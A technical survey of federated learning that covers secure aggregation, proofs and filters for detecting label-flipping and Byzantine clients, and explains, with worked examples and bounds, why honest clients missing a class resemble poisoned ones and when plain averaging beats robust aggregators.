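Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds the updates together.

Suppose three clients have 300 examples each, and the global model gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3. Clients 1 and 2 have no C, and client 3 has only C. After one full gradient step, C's bias changes by −1, −1 and +2, in units of a third of the step size. The protocol works with whole numbers that start again at zero after reaching a limit. If the limit is 100, −1 becomes 99. With masks of 30 for clients 1 and 2, 55 for clients 1 and 3, and 81 for clients 2 and 3, the clients send:

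| Client | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | +30, +55 | 84 |
| 2 | 99 | −30, +81 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | −55, −81 | 66 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To the server, each number sent looks like a random draw from 0 to 99, whatever the true value, so the server can't use it to test, compare or exclude a client. The sum is correct, but many different combinations of client values could produce it. Three clients with perfectly balanced data would also produce zero, as would a group made up of one balanced client, one with twice the usual share of C (+1) and one that had labelled all its Cs as B (−1).

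Phones often lose their connection, which leaves masks in the sum that nothing cancels. Each phone therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives them to the others, so that a large enough group can rebuild its masks if it drops out. But the server could falsely claim that a phone had dropped out and use the rebuilt masks to read its update. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask of its own. The others will help remove either a phone's shared masks or its second mask, but never both.

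With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each client exchanges masks with only some of the others. For $N$ clients, the server's workload then grows in proportion to $N\log N$ instead of $N^2$.

The sum still contains information about the group. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019) uses only the combined update to estimate how many clients hold a given label, assuming that the same label causes similar changes at different clients. A server might notice that very few clients in a round had examples of C, but not which clients lacked them. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) note in *Breaking Secure Aggregation* that the usual methods for reading an individual client's labels fail when the server has only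 the sum, but a dishonest server can still recover those labels by sending clients specially altered models.

### Testing the global model

The server can always test the global model, however little it can see of the updates. The recall of each class is particularly useful, and *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) gives an extreme example. In a test with 20 clients and skewed MNIST data, half the clients labelled all their zeros as fours. Under six existing methods, the global model recognised almost no zeros, yet its overall accuracy stayed above 80%.

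Low recall can have several causes. Suppose the four sources of HAM10000 train a model together and it stops recognising actinic keratoses. The Queensland practice, which has most of the images of that class, may have missed several rounds or mislabelled the images. Or the other clients may have taken so many local steps that their updates made the model less likely to predict the class. More training in Queensland would help if the practice had missed rounds, but would lower recall further if its labels were wrong.

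If the model classifies nearly every zero as a four, someone may have flipped the labels. But models also confuse similar classes without poisoning, as happened with dogs and cats in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments.

The server also knows which clients took part in each round, so it can look for clients whose participation coincides with lower recall. A single phone seldom takes part often enough for this to work, and hospitals usually take part in every round, which leaves few rounds without them to compare. A group of hospitals could repeat a round without one of them, but the difference between the two sums would reveal roughly what that hospital had sent. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites earlier research showing that a server can infer client data from the sums of many rounds unless it chooses the participants carefully. A client found by this search might also be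 an honest one that lacks the class.

The server needs test images of the affected class for any of this to work, and it probably won't have enough for a rare class. If it used the monitoring clinic's 24 melanomas as its test set, the measured recall of a model with a true recall of 70% would typically be off by about nine percentage points by chance, so a real drop of ten points would be hard to notice.

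### Proofs about hidden updates

Secure aggregation protects confidentiality, but it can't stop clients from sending malformed or harmful updates, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out. In the example with three clients, client 1 could send 60 instead of 84, and the server would accept the wrong sum.

A zero-knowledge proof can rule out some of these updates by showing the server that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing the value. In *RoFL* (2021), each client proves that its encrypted update is no larger than a limit set by the server. The limit can apply to each parameter separately or to the length of the whole update.

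The proofs take a lot of computation. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo measured the client's work on one thread of an Apple M4 processor at about 1.1 seconds for an update with roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one with roughly 16,000. For the larger update, the client had to send 660 kilobytes, about ten times the size of the parameters stored as 32-bit numbers. A simulated aggregation with 1,000 clients took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies. An earlier protocol with the same guarantees needed at least 203 to 341 seconds.

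The system is meant for small models, and the client's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, a client training ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, would need nearly three hours per round.

A size limit can stop an attacker from sending an enormous update, but Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo acknowledge that malicious clients can still misreport anything within the permitted range. An update trained on wrong labels can easily fall within that range. In the three-class example, a client that has labelled all its Cs as B has bias gradients of 0, −1/3 and +1/3, a vector of length 0.47. An honest client that has only C has bias gradients of 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, a vector of length 0.82. If the limit applied only to the bias gradients, any limit strict enough to reject the poisoned client would also reject the honest one.

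Clients can also prove that they carried out a training step correctly. This would limit a model poisoner to updates that some dataset could have produced, but it wouldn't stop a data poisoner, who already trains as prescribed. If a clinic labels melanomas as moles, the proof would confirm that it computed the gradient correctly from those wrong labels.

### Filtering updates without seeing them

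The server could also try to reject suspicious updates while they remain hidden. Many filters sort updates, take medians or measure distances between them, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why these operations take a lot of computation on hidden values. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs. On hidden values, stopping early would reveal where the numbers differ, so every comparison must take as much computation as the worst case, and sorting requires many comparisons.

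Their own system avoids part of the problem by letting the server see the updates. The server then proves to everyone else that it applied the agreed filter, which protects clients against a dishonest server but doesn't hide their updates from it. Producing and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they studied.

Lu's SRFed filters encrypted models. The clients give the server keys that let it compute one number for each layer, which measures how far the client's parameters extend in the direction of the global model's. A four-layer network is thus reduced to four numbers. The server groups clients with similar numbers into clusters and discards the cluster whose members agree least with one another. It then uses further keys from the clients to average the remaining models without decrypting them individually.

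When half the clients labelled zeros as fours, SRFed kept recall for zeros at 70%. On CIFAR-10, poisoned clients labelled aeroplanes as deer. With a concentration parameter of 0.6, recall for aeroplanes stayed at 70% or more, even when half the clients were poisoned. With a concentration parameter of 0.2, recall fell steadily as the share of poisoned clients grew.

These are good results for encrypted data, but the rule as described discards a cluster in every round, even when no client is poisoned. Lu measured accuracy and the attack's success rate, but not how many honest clients the filter removed. If a removed client was the only one with a certain class, the model would lose that class's examples for the round. The server also gets more information than it would with secure aggregation, because it can see a few numbers about each client and which clients the filter rejected.

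Encryption made training slow even for a small network on MNIST. SRFed took 28.7 hours, including 9.1 hours for filtering and averaging. ShieldFL, an earlier system that also filters encrypted updates, took 67.7 hours. ESB-FL, which encrypts updates but does not filter them, took 36.7 hours.

*SLVR* (2025) instead checks how updates affect accuracy while keeping them hidden. It first compares each update's size with a multiple of the median size. It then tests the client's model on validation data from other clients and compares the result with that of the previous global model. This comes closer to detecting wrong labels than a size limit does, but the outcome depends on which clients supply the validation data. An update that destroys the model's ability to recognise actinic keratoses can pass if none of those clients has examples of the disease, while an honest clinic that has never seen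 it may fail if several do.

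## Why an honest client with a missing class can look poisoned

An honest client that lacks a class can fail a server's checks because its update can be almost the same as a poisoned one. In the earlier example of label flipping, an honest client had 100 examples of A, 200 of B and none of C, and a poisoned client had 100 of each class but labeled every C as B. Their bias gradients are identical in a new model, so their updates can differ only in the weights.

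### Comparing the two updates

Suppose the last-layer weights are all zero and every image of a class has the same feature vector: $x_A$, $x_B$ or $x_C$. The weight gradients are then:

| Class | Honest client | Poisoned client | Honest minus poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-\tfrac29x_A+\tfrac29x_B$ | $-\tfrac29x_A+\tfrac19x_B+\tfrac19x_C$ | $\tfrac19(x_B-x_C)$ |
| B | $\tfrac19x_A-\tfrac49x_B$ | $\tfrac19x_A-\tfrac29x_B-\tfrac29x_C$ | $-\tfrac29(x_B-x_C)$ |
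| C | $\tfrac19x_A+\tfrac29x_B$ | $\tfrac19x_A+\tfrac19x_B+\tfrac19x_C$ | $\tfrac19(x_B-x_C)$ |

The gap is a multiple of $x_B-x_C$ in every row, so it shrinks as the features of B and C become more alike.

Whether a server could notice the gap depends on how much honest clients differ from one another. Add a third client, which is honest and has 100 correctly labelled examples of each class. If all feature vectors have length 1, the distances between the clients' last-layer gradients, biases included, are:

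| Cosine between features of B and C | Honest without C to poisoned | Honest without C to honest with all classes | Poisoned to honest with all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

In every row, the honest client without C is closer to the poisoned client than to the other honest client. A filter that measured each client's distance from the client with complete data would give the poisoned client and the honest client without C almost the same suspicion score.

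The gap can also vanish. If half of the honest client's 200 Bs have the features of a C, its gradient equals the poisoned client's. If the images are indistinguishable, the two updates match in every layer and after any number of local steps. A clinic with 200 moles, half of which look exactly like melanomas, would send the same update as a clinic with 100 moles and 100 melanomas that it had labelled as moles. Someone would have to re-examine the lesions to tell the clinics apart.

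These figures describe the start of training. Later on, the comparison depends on how well the global model recognises C. Suppose a trained model gives the right class a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each, and compare it with a model that mistakes C for B, giving images of C a 90% probability of being B. The bias gradient for C is then:

| Global model | Honest without C | Poisoned | Honest with all classes |
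|---|---|---|---|
| New | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Recognises all three classes | +0.05 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Mistakes C for B | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.28 |

The poisoned client stands out in the second row because its labels contradict the model's correct predictions. LFighter, a defence against label flipping that clusters clients' gradients, relies on this contrast. Peng and colleagues describe the contrast as growing during training. But it disappears if the attack succeeds or if the model has stopped recognising C for some other reason. The client with correct examples of C then has the unusual update, and an outlier filter is most likely to remove the one client that could repair the model.

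### Measuring skew and poisoning on the same scale

The three-client example is a special case of a more general problem. Peng and colleagues analyse it with two numbers, one for how far honest clients differ from each other and one for how far poisoned clients differ from them. Let $g_k$ be client $k$'s gradient and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the honest clients. The heterogeneity $\xi$ and the poisoning disturbance $A$ are the smallest numbers for which, at every setting of the model's parameters,

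$$\lVert g_k-\bar g\rVert\le\xi\ \text{ for every honest } k,\qquad \lVert g_k-\bar g\rVert\le A\ \text{ for every poisoned } k .$$

If $A$ is much larger than $\xi$, a poisoned update can lie far outside the range of the honest ones, where a filter can detect it. If $A$ and $\xi$ are similar, a filter can't reliably identify poisoned updates by distance alone.

With severe skew, honest and poisoned updates are similar, as the gradient formula shows. In a new model with ten classes, an image labelled 7 has a factor of −0.9 for class 7 and +0.1 for each of the other nine. Changing the label to 2 moves the −0.9 to class 2 and leaves the length of the gradient the same. A client that has only sevens and a client that has mislabelled all its images as twos therefore send gradients of the same length if their images have equally long average feature vectors.

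The proof makes this precise for softmax regression, a classifier that consists of just the last layer. If the features cannot be negative, then $\xi$ and $A$ are both at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average feature vector at any client, where $K$ is the number of classes. For $A$, this holds no matter how many labels are wrong. If each honest client has a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ is also at least

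$$\Bigl(1-\frac1R\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)$$

times the longest average among the $R$ honest clients. With nine honest clients and ten classes, that factor is 0.8. So $A$ can't exceed $\xi$ by more than a constant factor, provided the poisoned client's features are about as long as everyone else's.

However, the constant is large enough that, with ten classes, the two bounds together still allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$. Measurements during training give better evidence that $A$ and $\xi$ are close. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, $\xi$ rose as the data became more skewed, and it was close to $A$ when each client had one class.

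### A limit on every method

If the server can't tell who is poisoned, some error is unavoidable. Peng and colleagues measure this error as the squared length of $\bar g$, averaged over training. It is zero when the honest clients' data, taken together, give no reason to change the model. Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that are poisoned. For any method whose result doesn't depend on which clients are honest, there are problems on which the error is at least

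$$\frac{\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)}{8}.$$

The proof compares two situations, each with ten clients. In both, nine clients have one label on all their data and the tenth has another. In the first, the nine are honest and the tenth is poisoned. In the second, the tenth is honest and is the only client with correct examples of its class, while one of the nine is poisoned. The server receives the same ten updates either way, so it produces the same model.

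That model can't be right in both situations, because the honest clients' average gradients differ by $\delta c$ between them, where $c$ is the smaller of $A$ and $\xi$. For any model, at least one of the two averages has a length of at least $\delta c/2$. In the example, this minimum length is $0.05c$, or $0.0025c^2$ when squared, and averaging over training lowers the proof's bound by another factor of two.

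The second situation is a small example of the missing-class problem, because one honest client holds a class that the others lack. If the server removes the client that differs from the rest, it makes the right choice in the first situation but loses the class in the second.

The result concerns the worst case, on simple loss functions built for the proof, and real data may be easier. It also assumes that the server has only the clients' contributions. If the server also had trusted test images of the disputed class, or knew which hospital was reliable, it could tell the two situations apart. The error is an average over honest clients, so a small error doesn't guarantee good recall for a class that only one of them holds, or protection against a backdoor.

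### When plain averaging does best

Most robust aggregation rules limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest, so their guarantees depend on how far apart the honest updates are. Peng and colleagues describe a rule by a number $\rho$, where the rule's output is at most $\rho$ times as far from the honest average as the furthest honest update is. The error that remains after long training is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$. No rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when fewer than a third of the clients are poisoned.

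With plain averaging, the poisoned clients can shift the result by at most $\delta A$, and the remaining error is of order $\delta^2A^2$, with the same constant. If one client in ten is poisoned, the values to compare are $0.1A$ for the mean and at least $0.125\,\xi$ for a robust rule. The robust rule has the better guarantee with IID data, where $\xi$ is close to zero, but the mean has the better guarantee when each client has only one class, because $A$ and $\xi$ are then similar.

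The table gives the order of each error when $A$ and $\xi$ are similar. Centered clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average. The last two columns put numbers into the formulas, in units of $\xi^2$. The formulas omit constant factors, so these columns only show how fast each error grows.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
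|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.02 | 9 |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The mean's worst-case error matches the lower limit at every share of poisoned clients, so no other rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. This result is weaker than the paper's title, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators*, suggests. The entries for the robust rules are upper bounds, so their actual errors may always be lower. The entry for the trimmed mean also leaves out a factor that can grow with the number of honest clients.

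The experiments used nine honest clients and one poisoned client. The data were IID, moderately skewed (a Dirichlet parameter of 1) or divided so that each client had one class. The poisoned client relabelled every class $b$ as $9-b$. In a second version of the attack, it gave each image the label to which the current global model assigned the lowest probability.

For softmax regression on MNIST, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules when the data were IID. With moderate skew, FABA and LFighter did best. With one class per client, the mean did best, although every rule did much worse than a model trained without an attack. Part of that gap was unavoidable because the poisoned client had all the training images of one digit. The mean also did best for neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with one class per client, while the trimmed mean failed. With IID data, nearly all the rules,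 including the mean, did well on these networks.

A further test on MNIST varied both the skew and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. It gives these accuracies, in percent, for a two-layer network:

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
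| 0.05 | None | 94.7 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| 0.05 | All | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

In the rows without flipped labels, all ten clients were honest. At a parameter of 0.01, the trimmed mean was still 14 points less accurate than plain averaging, so the gap came from discarding honest contributions.

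However, the mean is not always the most accurate rule under skew. At 0.05, when the poisoned client flipped all its labels, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by eight points. Both were also more accurate than they had been without any attack, probably because they always remove a client and removed the conspicuous poisoned one when all its labels were wrong, but an honest one when there was no attack. When the poisoned client flipped just 40% of its labels, FABA's accuracy was 86.0% and the mean's was 94.7%, which fits this explanation.

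Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when honest data are very skewed or the poisoning disturbance is no larger than the differences between honest clients. The mean is also practical because it needs only the sum of the updates and so works with secure aggregation. But a server can't easily check whether the condition holds, because at best it can measure the spread of all the updates, not how much of that spread comes from honest clients.

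The experiments also differ from ordinary federated averaging because clients sent a contribution after every gradient step. The mean's 94.6% under severe skew therefore doesn't reflect the damage that many local steps can cause.

### When clients can send anything

The argument for the mean requires a bounded $A$, which wrong labels guarantee but model poisoning does not. If one of ten clients sends an update 1,000 times as long as the others, it moves the average by about 100 times the length of a normal update. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* that a single such client can destabilise training under plain averaging. Researchers use "Byzantine", a term from the study of unreliable computer networks, for clients that may send anything.

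Robust rules are necessary against such clients, but skew limits what they can achieve. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences between honest clients by two constants, $G$ and $B$. If $H$ is the set of honest clients, their gradients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity when

$$\frac1{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\lVert g_k-\bar g\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$$

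for all parameters. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ allows the disagreement to grow with the average gradient.

A small example shows why $B$ is needed. Two honest clients fit a single parameter $\theta$, and one client's gradient is $\theta$ while the other's is always zero. The average gradient is $\theta/2$, and each client's gradient differs from it by $\theta/2$, so the disagreement grows without limit as $\theta$ grows. But the gradients satisfy the condition exactly with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

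Earlier theory put the breakdown point, the share of corrupted clients at which no method can guarantee anything, at one half. Allouah and colleagues prove that it falls to

$$\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

That is a third for $B^2=1$, a quarter for $B^2=2$ and a tenth for $B^2=8$. Below the breakdown point, if $\delta$ now stands for the share of corrupted clients, the squared gradient can't be guaranteed to fall below

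$$\frac14\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\delta}\,G^2 .$$

The proof again uses two situations that the server can't tell apart. One group of clients has its lowest loss at one point, and an equally large group has its lowest loss at another. The remaining clients have a loss so flat that it is nearly the same at both points. One of the first two groups is corrupted, and the remaining clients provide little evidence about which. Something similar could happen if two hospitals gave the same kind of lesion different diagnoses and no other hospital had seen that kind.

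Allouah and colleagues tested whether robust rules break down this early in practice. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each with a single class, and between one and nine corrupted clients that sent updates with reversed signs. They tried four robust rules, first averaging each update with its nearest neighbours to make the rules more reliable. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were corrupted. The formula would give a breakdown point of one quarter if $B^2$ were 2, but the failure of four rules doesn't show that $B^2$ was 2 or rule out a better method.

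In the ten-client example, this limit equals the one for wrong labels. The honest client with the rare class is $0.8c$ from the honest average and the other eight are $0.1c$ away, so the mean squared distance is $0.08c^2$. Using that as $G^2$, with $B=0$ and one corrupted client in ten, the formula gives $0.0025c^2$, the same number as the two-situation argument for label poisoning. Wrong labels can therefore cause this part of the error without any tampering with the updates. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes Byzantine clients as indistinguishable from honest clients with outlying losses.

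Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the theory to gradients computed on small batches. They describe a robust rule by a number $\kappa$: the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the mean squared distance of the honest updates from that average. The remaining error has two parts. One comes from the randomness of small batches, and clients can remove it by averaging their gradients over successive steps, a technique called momentum. The other is of order

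$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

and momentum doesn't reduce it. With the best possible $\kappa$, which is $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, this has the same form as the limit that Allouah and colleagues found. The proof that the error is unavoidable uses a rule designed to err as much as its $\kappa$ allows, so a particular rule such as the median may do better.

Ruan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 honest clients and no attack. When the data were nearly IID and each gradient used a single image, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. When the data were severely skewed and batches were large, the robust rules stayed noticeably behind plain averaging, with or without momentum. This agrees with the accuracies Peng and colleagues measured without flipped labels.

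The limits would matter less if clients with different class frequencies could produce more similar gradients. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that reweighting examples by class can make the differences between honest clients vanish as their datasets grow. But a client can't give more weight to a class it has no examples of. The same paper finds that an attacker shifts the training objective most by putting all its weight on the class with the least weight among honest clients. If that class makes up 5% of the honest clients' objective, for instance, the attacker's objective overlaps with theirs by only 5%.

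Wrong labels and arbitrary updates place similar limits on how well a model fits the honest clients' training data, but they affect its performance on new data differently. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) study how much the finished model can change when one honest training example changes. A model that is very sensitive to single examples may do poorly on new ones.

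Even under data poisoning, changing a single example can reverse the update produced by a rule that selects clients. Suppose one of three clients may be poisoned and the server averages the two gradients that are closest together. If the gradients are 0, −1 and 0.99, the server averages the first and third and gets about 0.5. If the first client has 50 examples and one of them changes, its gradient can become −0.02. That is closer to the second client's gradient than to the third's, so the average becomes −0.51 and the model moves in the opposite direction.

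An attacker that can send arbitrary updates does more harm, because it can watch the training and react to such a change. A data poisoner must fix its dataset before training starts, and its gradients are still computed from the loss function. Boudou and colleagues prove that when at least a third of the clients are corrupted, the worst-case error on new data can be larger under arbitrary updates than under data poisoning. For 15 clients, the ratio of the two errors is about 2 with five corrupted clients and 3 with seven, up to a constant factor. Their simulations also show a gap with fewer corrupted clients, but it is an open question whether that gap is more than a constant factor. The proofs of correct training from the previous section could remove this extra harm if they also tied each client to a fixed dataset.

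### Networks without a server

Some systems have no server, so clients exchange models with their neighbours in a network and each combines the models it receives. A client sees only a few others, so one poisoned neighbour can supply a large share of its input. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares robust rules in this setting with a weighted mean. The weights add up to one across the models each client receives, and also across the models it sends.

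When $A$ and $\xi$ are similar, the error of the weighted mean is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned clients in the whole network. The best rule in a large family of robust rules has an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest share of poisoned models among those that any honest client combines, including its own. The family contains rules that return the honest value whenever the honest inputs agree and form a majority. Trimmed mean and FABA belong to it, but centered clipping does not.

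The shape of the network can make these two shares very different. In one experiment, nine honest clients formed a row and a poisoned client was connected to all of them. The honest client at each end combined its own model with its neighbour's and the poisoned one, so $\delta_{\max}$ was 1/3 although only a tenth of the clients were poisoned. The formulas therefore give robust rules an error about eleven times as large. When the clients had no classes in common, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule, both for softmax regression on MNIST and for the larger ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Trimmed mean and FABA lost a great deal of accuracy.

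In another experiment, the ten clients formed a line, and the poisoned client separated the honest ones into two groups. A rule that ignored the poisoned client also cut the groups off from each other, and each group had classes the other lacked. The weighted mean again did best. This was possible because a client with wrong labels still combines and passes on its neighbours' models as prescribed, so what one group learned reached the other. A client that sent arbitrary models from the same position could have corrupted everything that passed between the groups.

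As in federated learning with a server, the weighted mean's advantage depended on how skewed the clients' data was. When clients in the first of these networks had IID data, robust rules did better.

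## How filters and robust aggregation perform when classes are missing

A filter must assume something about how poisoned updates differ from honest ones. Krum and the median assume that honest updates lie close together, FoolsGold assumes that poisoned ones do, and FLTrust assumes that honest updates resemble one the server computes from its own data. Missing classes can make all of these assumptions false, though each failure disadvantages different clients.

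A small example with five clients and no attacker helps to compare filters and robust aggregation. The clients have equal amounts of data. Four have twice as many examples of class B as of class A and none of class C, and the fifth has only class C. The global model gives each class a probability of 1/3 on every image.

### Selecting the closest update

Krum replaces the average with a single client's update, the one that lies closest to its neighbours. The server first decides how many poisoned clients, $f$, it wants to tolerate among $n$. It then gives each update $g_i$ the score

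$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $g_i$, and uses the update with the lowest score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe Krum as the first rule with a proof that it tolerates arbitrary updates. The proof needs $n$ to be larger than $2f+2$ and assumes IID data.

With five clients and $f=1$, each client's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates. The four clients without C have identical bias gradients, so their scores are zero. The fifth client's squared distance from each of them is 14/9, which gives it a score of about 3.1. Krum therefore uses one of the other four updates, and C's bias falls as if no client had any examples of C.

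A variant called Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, it would include the client with C only if it averaged all five updates. Multi-Krum does help when each client has a different class. With ten such clients, the single update that Krum picks covers only one class, while an average of seven updates covers seven.

### Outvoting the only client with a class

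The coordinate-wise median doesn't reject whole updates. It takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value among the clients. For the bias of C, four clients send a negative change and one sends a positive change, so the middle value is always negative. The table shows the changes after one gradient step, in units of the step size, as the model's probability for C falls:

| Probability of C | Each client without C | Client with C | Mean | Median |
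|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 20% | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5% | −0.05 | +0.95 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The mean stops lowering the bias at 20%, which is C's share of the pooled data, and raises it again below that. The median keeps lowering the bias because it depends only on the middle value. As the model gets worse at recognising C, the client with C sends a larger update to raise the bias, but the size of that update doesn't affect the median.

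The trimmed mean also removes the fifth client's contribution to C, even if the server discards only the highest and lowest values of each parameter. A class still affects the average only if more clients have it than the number of values the server trims at each end. When three of ten clients have C and the server trims two values at each end, one of the six remaining values comes from a client with C, so C's weight in the average falls from three tenths to one sixth.

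Unlike Krum, these rules still count any ordinary values a client has for other parameters when its values for C are extreme.

### Filters that look at the last layer

Label flipping changes only a small part of a large network's update, so a filter that measures the whole update can easily miss it. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a network of about 11 million parameters, training the same client's model once with correct labels and once with cats labelled as dogs. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, but it was 69 degrees for the last layer alone and 115 degrees for the last-layer parameters of the two affected classes.

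Tolpegin and colleagues had already used this idea in a detector. As Jebreel and colleagues describe it, the server takes the last-layer weights for the class that an attacker is suspected of relabelling. It compresses them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the clients differ most. It then excludes the updates that differ from the majority. If the suspect class isn't known, the server has to try every class.

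Tolpegin and colleagues tested the detector only on IID data, where every honest client has examples of the suspected class. If most clients lack the class, their updates lower the weights for that class, while updates from the few clients with correct examples raise them. The detector would then probably exclude the clients with correct examples. Decaf, the method described earlier for finding missing classes, relies on the same contrast in the weights.

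Jebreel and colleagues' own defence, LFighter, has two procedures. The first is for data that are IID or mildly skewed:

1. The server adds up the size of the last-layer gradient for each class across all clients and picks the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
2. It sorts the clients' gradients for those two classes into two clusters.
3. It scores each cluster by multiplying its share of the clients by a measure of how much its members' directions differ, and discards the cluster with the lower score.

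A small cluster and a tightly packed one therefore both look suspicious. The server always discards one of the clusters, even if no client is poisoned. In the five-client example, the client with C would form its own cluster, which would get the lowest possible score because it has no internal differences. This is consistent with LFighter's loss of accuracy in Peng and colleagues' experiments when every client was honest.

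The second procedure is for clients that each have a single class. The server clusters their updates with a method that can find any number of groups, so that each class forms its own group. If two groups have their largest gradient for the same class, one of them may consist of clients that mislabelled their data as that class, and the server discards the smaller group. It also discards every update that belongs to no group.

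Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter and the median on MNIST with 100 clients, each holding images of only one digit. Ten clients had sevens, and some of them labelled their sevens as ones. LFighter removed the poisoned clients without removing any honest ones, while the median lost a great deal of accuracy. But every digit had about ten clients, so each honest client had others to form a group with. A group needs at least two members, so a client that was the only one with its class would be excluded in every round.

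More recent clustering filters rely on similar assumptions. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) turns each client's parameters into a string of symbols, to exaggerate the differences between clients, and then clusters the clients. If there is more than one cluster, the method treats this as an attack, divides the clients into two groups and flags the smaller one. Honest clients with different sets of classes could also form more than one cluster.

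### When similarity looks suspicious

FoolsGold starts from the observation that attackers working together send similar updates because they share a goal. The server adds up each client's last-layer updates across rounds, compares the directions of these sums and gives less weight to clients whose sums point in very similar directions.

FoolsGold protects the fifth client in the example, because its update is unlike any other. It treats the four clients without C as if they were colluding attackers and reduces their weight, so the model learns less about A and B. In Jebreel and colleagues' test with one digit per client, FoolsGold performed poorly because it penalised honest clients that had the same digit.

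IID data can cause the same problem. On IID MNIST, honest clients resembled one another so closely that FoolsGold penalised them and let some attackers through, and the attack succeeded almost every time. FoolsGold worked well on IID CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied, but its performance there dropped substantially with mild skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 1). FoolsGold needs honest clients to differ from one another, but not so much that the attackers' similarity no longer stands out.

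### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server with some trustworthy examples doesn't have to rely on the majority. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update $g_0$ from a small clean dataset in every round. Each client then gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$S_i=\max\Bigl(0,\frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\Bigr),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

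The second formula scales every update to the length of the server's and averages them, weighted by trust score, so a client gains nothing by sending a very large update.

The scores depend heavily on which classes the server has. The table gives them for the last layer of a new model with three classes whose features are at right angles to one another. The server has equal numbers of examples of each class it holds:

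| Client | Server has A, B and C | Server has only A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A and twice as many B | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Only C | 0.41 | 0 |
| Equal numbers, but every C labelled B | 0.35 | 0.82 |

Even when the server has all three classes, the honest client with only C gets hardly more trust than the poisoned one. When the server has no C, it ignores the C-only client and trusts the poisoned client more than the honest client with complete data. The trust scores would change as the model learned, but the server has no way to identify a useful contribution to a class missing from its own data.

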